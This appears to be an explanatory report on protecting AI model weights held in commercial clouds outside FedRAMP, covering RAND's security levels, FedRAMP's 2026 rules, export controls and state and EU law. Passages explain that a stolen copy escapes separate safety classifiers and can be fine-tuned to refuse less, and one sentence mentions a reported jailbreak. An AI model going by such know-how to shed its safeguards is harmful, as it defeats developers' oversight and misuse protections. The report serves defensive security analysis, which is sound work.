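# Security of AI model weights in commercial clouds outside FedRAMP

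## What are model weights, and how do they come to sit in a commercial cloud?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training starts from nearly random weights and adjusts them until the predictions are good. The developer stores the finished weights, the product of its chips, data and research, in a very large set of files. Anyone who has those files and knows how the model uses the weights can run it without the developer.

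The weights of most leading models sit in ordinary commercial data centres. Some of these belong to the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Others belong to GPU clouds, smaller providers that mainly rent out AI chips. These weights mostly sit outside FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services before federal agencies use them. An environment's certification status does not show whether it would stop a particular thief, though people often assume it does.

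### A stolen copy and stolen access

If a thief steals a customer's access key, the thief's questions still go to the developer's servers, where filters check them and logs record them, and the developer can cancel the key. These controls don't apply to a thief who has the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, concluded that such a thief needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are old, but the gap is so wide that later price changes hardly affect the comparison.

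Many safeguards are also separate from the weights, so stealing the weights does not bring them along. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of the Claude models assesses its own risks, describes real-time classifiers that guard its stronger models against misuse, along with later monitoring of conversations. Small separate models do some of this screening, so a thief who copies the main model can run it without them. The copy keeps the refusals that the model learned in training, but the developer cannot recall it, and whoever holds it can train it to refuse less. Anthropic itself uses extra training for a legitimate version of this, so that its Claude Gov models refuse fewer national-security requests.

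A further, smaller loss is that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

### How big the files are

The size follows from two numbers, the count of parameters (individual weights) $N$ and the bits that store each one, $b$:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

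A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding each one to four bits reduces this to half a terabyte. The rounding lowers quality somewhat, but RAND judged that four-bit versions perform decently and advised defenders to assume that a thief would take one. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte".

Size is one of the few advantages defenders have, because large files take a long time to steal over a slow connection. Developers set egress limits (caps on how fast data can leave an environment) partly for that reason. A limit calculated for the 2-terabyte version is four times too high if the thief can use the four-bit one. The gap may be even larger, because many models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network work on any given token. RAND warned that even a quarter of the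 weights might carry dangerous capabilities. It advised assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory, which for the trillion-parameter example means 200 gigabytes or less.

Size also affects how much hardware a thief needs. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte version needs at least 25 chips just to hold the weights. The half-terabyte version needs seven, so it fits on a single eight-chip server, with a little memory left for running the model.

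### From the training run to the chip

During training, the weights are split across thousands of chips and change at every step. The training software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, and so nearly as valuable to a thief. After training, researchers need copies to test and fine-tune, staff use the model internally, and the public-facing service needs more copies. RAND treats training, research, internal use and the public service as four environments that each need protection, and adds a fifth for cases where another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

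Cloud companies group their data centres into regions. Commercial regions are open to ordinary customers, while government regions, such as AWS GovCloud, are separate and reserved for government and approved users. A developer with customers on several continents will usually send additional copies of the weights to several commercial regions, so that answers arrive quickly and one failure doesn't take down the whole service. In each region, a server reads the weights from storage and loads them into the memory of its accelerators, the AI chips that run the model.

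Encryption normally covers the first parts of this route. Storage services encrypt files on disk, and network software encrypts them in transit between sites. RAND recommends both even at its most basic level of security, and from the next level up it also recommends 256-bit encryption in storage and a dedicated system for managing the keys. But a chip has to do arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers, so on ordinary hardware the weights are readable in accelerator memory during training and whenever the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using special hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated even in use.

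Encryption on disk protects model weights well against someone who steals a drive, but it does little against an intruder who has taken over an account with permission to load the model, because the storage service will decrypt the files for the intruder as it would for the rightful user.

### Renting machines or supplying a service

Weights reach a commercial cloud through two kinds of business arrangement. In the simpler one, a developer rents machines, runs its own software on them and keeps the weights in its own cloud account. Its customers connect to the developer and may never learn which cloud it uses.

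The other route is a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use a model without receiving its weights. The developer supplies the model and the cloud company sells access to it, often alongside rival models. Depending on the arrangement, the cloud company may also run the servers and the software that load the weights, which gives it a larger role in protecting them than if it only rented out servers.

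One model can take both routes at once. In February 2026 Anthropic listed four "surfaces" where customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model: Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and its own direct service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same four. The list doesn't show how many copies of a model exist or which company's machines hold them. Still, it is hard to sell a model this widely without keeping it in several places, and RAND stressed that one less secure copy can undo good security everywhere else.

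The exception on Anthropic's list was Claude Gov, which ran on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds for users who had at least a Secret clearance and worked from accredited networks. Its most capable version was built from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the public. Isolated clouds like these can protect what government users type and the special training in that version, but they can do much less to protect the underlying capabilities, because Anthropic sold a model with closely related weights from ordinary data centres.

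### Who has to secure what

Cloud companies and their customers divide the work of security, an arrangement the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The cloud company looks after the buildings, the hardware, the physical network and the software that keeps its tenants (customers who share the cloud) apart. The customer decides who may log in, what each account may do, where copies may go and what software runs on the rented machines. In a managed service, the cloud company takes on more of these tasks.

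The customer does a large share of the security work, as Anthropic's controls show. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company blocks attempts to write weights to storage outside its security perimeter, and it rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. The cloud provider supplies tools for several of these controls, but Anthropic decides which of its employees should have access to the weights.

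A customer's mistakes can expose data even when the cloud's own defences are working. One incident RAND cites involved an unsecured 6.5-terabyte Pegasus Airlines data store on AWS, more than three times the size of the trillion-parameter model above.

### What it means to be outside FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, gives US agencies a common way to assess the security of a cloud service, authorise its use and keep checking it afterwards. Each assessment covers a defined set of systems, people and services, called the authorization boundary. Weights are outside FedRAMP when the environment that holds them is outside any such boundary. This can happen in a building that also houses an assessed service, so the distinction doesn't simply match the split between government and commercial regions. Nobody has checked an environment outside the boundary against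 FedRAMP's requirements, so its protection could be worse or better than the programme requires.

### RAND's five security levels

How well model weights are protected depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report therefore defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker. RAND drew them up after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes |
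|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Individual professionals; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attempts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run such operations over 100 times a year |
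| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such states put first |

The lowest security levels assume attackers with few resources. According to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development that uses RAND's attacker classes, an amateur has up to $1,000 and several days, and a professional opportunist has up to $10,000 and several weeks. SL2 also does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Even the higher levels do not guarantee protection. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations in the corresponding class, and RAND describes an SL5 system only as one for which such a claim could plausibly be made.

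Behind the levels is a catalogue of 38 attack routes in nine categories, and the itemised list does add up to 38. It runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The experts thought eight of the routes probably out of reach for anyone below the SL4 class of attacker. On the defensive side, the overview tables contain 164 measures if one counts each entry once: 26 at SL1, 40 at SL2, 40 at SL3, 41 at SL4 and 17 at SL5. Some entries bundle several demands together, so a different way of counting would give a slightly different total. The levels are cumulative, which means that a system at SL3 needs 106 of these measures. (The 44 attack routes in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' follow-up are a separate list, for the theft of research ideas. That report keeps the 2024 levels for weights and renames them WSL1 to WSL5.)

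The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but differed over details at SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the lists as a rough tool for calibration, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company that carries out every SL3 measure can reasonably expect SL3 protection, but is not guaranteed it.

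RAND's benchmarks give a first idea of where an ordinary cloud stands. RAND accepts that standard cloud providers' data centres meet SL2's requirement for guarded buildings. At SL3, it asks for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud but not standard AWS, and for machines that the developer doesn't share with other organisations. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service would meet SL4's requirement for isolated storage, though a more "boutique" one might.

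## What does FedRAMP require of a cloud service?

FedRAMP protects the government's data when an agency uses a private company's cloud. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. Its requirements cover the machines, people and software that could expose or corrupt federal data. None of them is specifically about model weights, which usually come under FedRAMP only because the model processes an agency's queries.

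### From the boundary to an agency's decision

The cloud provider first works out what the assessment must cover. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This test replaces FedRAMP's traditional way of drawing an authorization boundary. Providers no longer have to produce a single diagram of every service and data flow, as FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) explains, but they still have to decide what falls inside the boundary. Schellman, an assessment firm, notes that providers now make this decision themselves and can leave out any service that neither handles federal data nor could affect it.

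Next the provider assembles a certification package. FedRAMP (2026) requires an overview of the service, a record of how the provider meets each requirement, and a sample of the reports that agencies will receive later. The provider must have checked the package's accuracy within the previous seven days. For most certifications, an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises must also have tested the service within the previous three months. If the test is between three and nine months old, the assessor can limit the review to what has changed. The provider hires the assessor and remains responsible for everything in the package.

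On the older route to certification, Rev5, an agency normally sponsors the service. The agency must complete its own review and send FedRAMP a signed "authorization to operate" before FedRAMP certifies the service. On the newer route, 20x, FedRAMP certifies the service directly, and agencies become involved afterwards.

On both routes, each agency decides for itself whether to use the service. A "FedRAMP authorization" never accepted the risk on behalf of every agency, but many people inside and outside government thought it did. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives this confusion as a reason for switching to "certification". An agency is supposed to rate its own system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a failure would do. It then reads the package and judges whether the service is protected well enough for that use.

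Providers must also keep meeting FedRAMP's requirements to stay certified. FedRAMP introduced tests of whether providers respond to emergency messages after its messages about a real emergency, a possible compromise of Cisco devices, failed to reach providers. In July 2026, it tested the providers of 662 certified services (FedRAMP, 2026). The test checked little more than whether someone reads the security inbox, but ten services failed even after repeated reminders, and FedRAMP warned that they would lose certification.

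### The 2026 rules and the four classes

On 24 June, FedRAMP (2026) released its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which apply to both routes. Providers have been able to adopt them since 4 July, and the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. According to *Time for a Change* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the last grace periods end on 1 February 2028. The rules replace the Low, Moderate and High levels with certification classes.

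| Class | Closest older label | Agency use for which FedRAMP presumes it adequate | Controls on the Rev5 route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses, such as processing public information | No list of its own; relies on an earlier outside assessment |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems | 155 |
| C | Moderate | Most low- or moderate-impact systems | 322 |
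| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | 409 |

The control totals come from counting the controls listed in the new rules. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* gives 156, 323 and 410 for the lists that FedRAMP published in 2023. Each list now has one fewer control because FedRAMP has abolished "plans of action and milestones", in which providers recorded weaknesses they had not yet fixed.

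FedRAMP states that its classes show "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security or protection provided". Assurance here means how much a provider tells agencies about its security, how often and in what detail. FedRAMP adds that many services with world-class security choose Class A or B so they can charge the government roughly what they charge everyone else.

On the Rev5 route, a Class D provider must address 87 more controls than a Class C provider, and an assessor tests the result. The higher class therefore gives an agency reason to believe that particular defences exist. FedRAMP also lets agencies use the classes as a quick guide to how much a provider has invested in security.

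### The move to 20x

Rev5 asked providers for long written descriptions of their controls. The 20x route asks them to measure results against "Key Security Indicators", which cover matters such as restricting network traffic and logging changes. At Class C, a provider needs at least two automated checks for each indicator and six months of results. Class D will require four automated checks per indicator and 18 months of results. A new service without that much history can still qualify if it has set up the measurements and commits to maintaining them.

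FedRAMP opened 20x applications for Class A on 3 August 2026 and for Classes B and C on 31 August. It will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP says existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least 31 December 2028 unless it receives other instructions, though Crowell & Moring treats that date as the planned end.

The 20x pilot for Class D has not begun. In July, FedRAMP (2026) expected to run it in late 2026 and to open the class formally in early 2027. In September, FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposed taking applications from 1 to 4 December and admitting at most ten participants. The compliance firm Lazarus Alliance reports in *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a page updated on 29 November, that FedRAMP has since delayed the pilot until January 2027 and extended the phase to at least June. For now, a provider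 that wants Class D must find an agency sponsor and use Rev5. If the pilot slips much further, new services could have no way to apply for Class D for a period after 11 June.

So far FedRAMP has designed 20x only for services that run on infrastructure with a Rev5 certification. An AI developer can therefore get a fairly quick 20x certification for software that it runs on a certified hyperscaler. A company that operates its own data centres, as many GPU clouds do, still needs Rev5 to certify them. FedRAMP plans to add 20x rules for such companies in 2027.

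### What Class D demands

Rev5 takes its controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST maintains. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces the NIST wording and marks the classes that need each control. These are the Class D requirements that matter most for weights:

| Area | What Class D requires | What Class D adds to Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Multi-factor login, the fewest privileges each job needs, regular review of those privileges | Limits on simultaneous sessions and on using privileged commands over a network; identity checks in person |
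| Encryption | Encryption in transit, in storage and for backups, with managed keys | A way to keep data available if users lose their keys |
| Personnel | Screening, access agreements, removal of access when staff leave | Screening of developers, automated steps when staff leave, a procedure for insider incidents |
| Physical protection | Controlled entrances, visitor records, alarms and surveillance | Separate control and monitoring of physical access to the system itself |
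| Boundary defence | Blocking traffic unless a rule allows it, and analysing traffic for covert exfiltration | Preventing exfiltration, isolating components, seeing into encrypted traffic |
| Patching | Scanning for flaws, fixing them, and setting target times for repairs | Searching old logs for signs that someone has already used a newly found flaw |
| Logging | Recording events, protecting the records, comparing records from different systems | Keeping logs on separate machines, real-time alerts when logging fails, matching logs with physical monitoring |
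| Incident response | A tested plan, with automated help for handling and reporting | A joint response team and simulated incidents |

The most relevant addition is the "Prevent Exfiltration" control. Class C requires a provider to look for hidden transfers of data. Class D also requires it to prevent them and to test whether it can. This is close to what a developer wants for its weights, but the control does not require a provider to limit how much data can leave, and a 2-terabyte model file is an unusual thing to defend. FedRAMP left NIST's "dual authorization" control, which requires two people to approve an action, out of every class. A service can therefore reach Class D without the second approval that Anthropic requires for access to weights.

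The class also does not determine how strict most controls are. NIST leaves blanks in many of them, such as how often to review accounts or how soon to disable unused ones. FedRAMP used to fill in most of these blanks, but under the new rules providers do. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that providers tended to treat its minimums as maximums. If FedRAMP required something every 30 days, providers promised it every 30 days, even when their commercial service did it daily. FedRAMP expects the change to improve security, and it might, because providers will have to record what they actually do. But two Class D services can now make quite different promises, and an agency has to read both packages to find the differences.

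FedRAMP has also relaxed its encryption rule. FIPS 140 is the federal standard for testing encryption modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. FedRAMP used to treat all federal customer data as sensitive enough to require modules that meet this standard. It now expects them only for sensitive data and asks providers to document where they use them, so that agencies can judge for themselves. Weights usually belong to the developer and are not federal customer data, so the FIPS rule does not clearly apply to them. The general controls on stored data still do, and a provider may well encrypt weights to the same standard.

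From 7 December 2026, every certified service must follow tighter rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to speed up. FedRAMP called the monthly scans that most Rev5 services relied on "insufficient". Providers must assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw unless there is evidence that they can't. Providers must also meet CISA's deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to be using, unless there is a valid technical reason not to. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027.

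According to Elevate Consult, a provider must first judge whether an incident could affect an agency and, if so, report it to FedRAMP and the affected agencies. Mondaq's *Leveling Up* reports that FedRAMP's April proposal for these procedures also required notice to CISA when an incident affected the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. A thief who copied model weights without touching agency data would seriously harm the developer, but the provider might reasonably conclude that these rules did not require it to report the theft.

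### One model with copies on both sides of the boundary

Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model in a commercial data centre. The developer sells the model to the public from three commercial regions and to federal agencies from one government region, where the service has Class D certification.

The boundary includes the copy of the weights in the government region's storage, because anyone who altered that file could change the answers agencies receive. It also includes the copies in the memory of the chips that run the model for agencies, because those chips handle federal data directly. The boundary covers the systems that manage the encryption keys and the accounts of administrators who can reach the servers. If an agency fine-tunes the model on its own records, the new version belongs inside the boundary too, because it may retain traces of those records.

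The FedRAMP boundary doesn't include the training checkpoints, the copies that researchers use for experiments, the copy behind the developer's internal tools, or the copies in the three commercial regions. The machines that hold these don't handle federal data, but they may all store the same 2-terabyte file, or something close to it.

It is harder to decide whether the boundary should include the release system, which copies the finished weights from the developer's ordinary storage into the government region. Someone who tampered with the weights on the way could corrupt the service, so the developer has good reason to include it. The developer could also check the file on arrival, and Class D requires signed components. But someone who only read the file before it left would not affect any federal data, so FedRAMP's test can cover tampering at this stage of the supply chain while leaving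 theft out of scope. A thief who only wants the weights could take any of several copies, and the certified one is probably not the easiest to take.

Rev5 typically leads a provider to build a separate "gov cloud" version of its product, as FedRAMP acknowledged in May 2026. One aim of 20x is to get the ordinary commercial product certified, which would let agencies use the same service as everyone else. A developer that got its commercial product certified would bring the copies of the weights behind its public service inside a FedRAMP boundary, but its training and research copies would still be outside.

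### What a certificate covers

A certificate therefore applies only to a particular service in particular locations, and a company can have both certified and uncertified services. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's online Marketplace has listed the services that each certificate covers. It also lists the outside products a service depends on and separates the certified ones from the rest, because a certified service may rely on uncertified products.

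Some ordinary commercial regions are certified too. AWS's US East and US West regions are certified at the old Moderate level and its GovCloud at High, while Google has High certification for many services in its commercial cloud. But these certifications cover only the cloud company's part of the work, so a developer that rents machines in one of these regions still needs a separate assessment for the service it runs on them.

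The new rules also require a provider to publish a Secure Configuration Guide that sets out the customer's responsibilities. An agency that ignores the guide can run a certified service in a configuration that nobody has assessed.

### Which AI services are certified

In the autumn of 2026, the AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under 20x, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, FedScoop, 3 November 2026). The certification covers Perplexity's enterprise product and the platform that lets other software use its service. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the 20x pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B. Pilot services will lose their status unless they show that they meet the complete rules. Companies including Anthropic had begun the process for nearly 100 products.

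FedRAMP certificates cover services that agencies use. ChatGPT's certificate does not mean that an assessor has examined the clusters where OpenAI trains its models, since FedRAMP's scope test would normally exclude them.

Agencies can also use models through the hyperscalers, which obtained their certifications through Rev5. Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in Azure Government were both certified at the High level before Class D replaced it. The strongest FedRAMP status for a language model has therefore come through managed services for which the cloud company is the certified provider.

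### Military and classified clouds

The Defense Department adds its own requirements and grades clouds by "impact level". Level 2 is for public and other less sensitive information, and the department has accepted FedRAMP's Moderate level for it. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 5 also covers unclassified national security systems and requires stronger separation from tenants outside the federal government. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Elevate Consult notes that confusion between these levels and FedRAMP's similarly named old labels was one reason against the old labels.

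FedRAMP does not cover classified information. Cloud companies host that information in separate regions with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet, and defence and intelligence agencies accredit these regions under their own rules. Claude Gov ran in such regions. A thief on the public internet could not log in to them with a stolen password, but that isolation did not protect the commercial copies of the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.5.

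## Does any law require model weights to be kept in a certified environment?

As of December 2026, no US federal law and no state or EU law on advanced AI requires a company to keep its own model weights in a FedRAMP-certified environment. Some rules restrict where government data can go. Others require large developers to protect their weights but let them decide most of the details. The closest to a fixed standard was a January 2025 export rule that borrowed FedRAMP High's controls, but the Commerce Department never enforced it.

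| Rule | Whom it binds | What it protects | Certified environment? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP law and policy | Federal agencies, and cloud providers through their contracts | Federal data | Usually | In force |
| Defence contract clause on outside clouds | Defence contractors | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent | In force |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Companies sending advanced weights abroad | Weights of the most advanced closed models | No, but FedRAMP High controls and a yearly outside check | Never enforced; reportedly repealed in November |
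| June 2026 letter | Anthropic | Two named models | No such condition made public | Withdrawn |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Weights, among other things | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Large AI developers | Public safety, through developers' own frameworks | No | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Models and the infrastructure that holds them | No | In force; the Code is voluntary |

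### Rules that protect government data

The FedRAMP law mainly binds federal agencies, and cloud providers comply because they want to sell to those agencies. A developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore FedRAMP.

Defence contractors have a stricter duty. They often hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for military equipment. Under a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, a contractor that uses an outside cloud to store, process or transmit this information must ensure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline, now roughly Class C. Under a December 2023 Defense Department memo, a provider without a FedRAMP certificate counts as equivalent only if it meets the whole baseline and a FedRAMP-recognised assessor confirms this.

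This matters for AI because both a prompt and the model's answer can contain controlled information. A contractor's engineer who pastes a restricted drawing into an ordinary commercial chatbot may put the company in breach of contract. The company can instead use a certified service or run an open model on its own machines. In November 2025 the department also began writing its CMMC programme, which checks contractors' own systems, into new contracts. At Level 2, the usual level for controlled information, a contractor must meet 110 requirements from another NIST standard, SP 800-171.

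None of this turns the developer's general model into controlled information. Answering a prompt doesn't change the weights, so they don't store the contractor's drawing. Weights fine-tuned on controlled data may need the same protection as the data, as with weights fine-tuned on an agency's records. A model built under a defence contract may also need that protection if the contract restricts the resulting model.

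Congress came closer to protecting the weights themselves in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, including model weights, that covers theft and insider threats. But the framework binds a company only once the department puts it into contracts, so it still applies only to companies that choose to sell to the military.

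### The export rule that borrowed FedRAMP High

Export controls can apply to companies that don't sell to the government. In its last week in office, the Biden administration used them to regulate model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

The Framework created a new export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations, including fine-tuning. It exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since a thief would gain nothing that wasn't already public. The Framework singled out weights because a thief could instantly copy them anywhere, and one theft might permanently give a terrorist group a model's full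 abilities.

Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. The department expected to refuse one unless the destination was on a list of 18 allies and partners. There was also a broad exception for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed country. They could keep weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, provided the data centre met these conditions, among others:

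- The data centre had to meet the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High, plus nine further controls from the same NIST catalogue.
- An assessor that had already completed a FedRAMP High certification had to attest to this every year.
- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to decide how fast each interface to the weights needed to send out data, and cap it at that rate.
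- The operator had to vet staff and run a programme against insider threats. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

This rule required a data centre to meet FedRAMP's controls, which it could do without FedRAMP certification or any federal customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* shortened the condition to "compliance with FedRAMP High", which is easy to mistake for certification.

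The dedicated devices and output caps went beyond FedRAMP High, so the rule's drafters apparently didn't think its controls were enough for weights. They also set a stricter rule for any interface fast enough to leak the whole model within six months: it could give access only through a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one that answers prompts. For the 2-terabyte model used as an example earlier, the threshold works out at

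$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 127{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}$$

or about one megabit per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. If the thief needed only 200 gigabytes, the threshold would be a tenth of that. Almost any useful connection to the weights would therefore have fallen under the stricter rule, including a busy public chatbot's, and the operator would have had to secure the channel against attempts to extract the model.

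Even if fully enforced, the Framework would have left a large gap, because it was meant to control how companies stored advanced weights outside the United States. A developer that trained a model in Virginia and kept every copy there wasn't exporting anything. The Framework also put no new limits on foreign customers who used a model over the internet, because that use didn't move the weights.

### What became of the Framework

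Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025 and to meet the security conditions for weights by 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework and had told its staff not to enforce it.

The formal repeal took much longer. The department sent the White House a final rule for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Framework was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it were not. ECCN 4E091 therefore remained in the regulations for about 18 months, but nobody enforced it.

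That period appears to have ended on 19 November 2026, when a new export rule took effect. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the department formally repealed the Framework and exempted US-headquartered companies in five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the same exemption as part of the November rule, so both almost certainly describe the same rule. If the repeal covers the whole Framework, it also removed the category for weights.

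In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. This limits who can rent the machines, which is separate from how well an operator protects the weights on them.

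### The June 2026 letter about Claude Fable 5

While the Framework was not being enforced, the Commerce Department applied its export powers to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It sent Anthropic a letter about them on 12 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the department sent the letter.

The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to ensure it complied. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's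 safeguards.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that nobody needed a licence any longer to export or transfer either model. This included "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. Anthropic also added filters to block more cybersecurity tasks.

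So the letter restricted people's access to the models. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Lutnick's post mentions a required type of data centre or a security standard for stored weights. But the government restricted two named models in an afternoon without relying on a published standard, and it could presumably attach hosting conditions to a licence in the same way.

### State laws on large developers

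California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about the same threshold as the Framework's. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must each publish a safety framework. This must describe, among other things, the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, although a company could argue that the term covers only the weights of models not yet on sale.

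The law doesn't specify a security standard. A developer must explain how it takes national and international standards and industry best practice into account, but it chooses which ones to use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. This gives a developer some reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver, but customers and rivals can read the promises, and a very weak one would be embarrassing.

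SB 53 is weak on reporting theft. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but stolen weights count under the relevant heading only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model and kept it, the developer might not have to report the theft under that heading.

None of the laws in California, New York and Illinois requires developers to keep model weights in a certified environment. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its act to follow California's law closely, so it too relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves, although they will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois takes a similar approach but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If those audits examine weight security closely, they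 could do more to protect weights than another published framework would.

Ordinary business law also gives developers some reason to secure their weights. US trade-secret law protects a secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it, so a developer that left its weights exposed could find it harder to sue a thief. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the theft of a leading model probably would matter to them.

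### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers weights more directly. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The cybersecurity requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later.

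The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code lists specific protections for weights, such as encrypting them, recording every device that stores them, reviewing the software that can reach them and limiting how fast data can leave. A signatory can use other methods if they achieve the same goal.

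The Code is more detailed than the state laws. Several of its protections resemble the Framework's, but it doesn't require FedRAMP controls or a yearly attestation. It exempts a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. Its reporting rule is much stronger than California's. A signatory should send the authorities a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach involving the theft of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its security is adequate.

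### Bills in Congress

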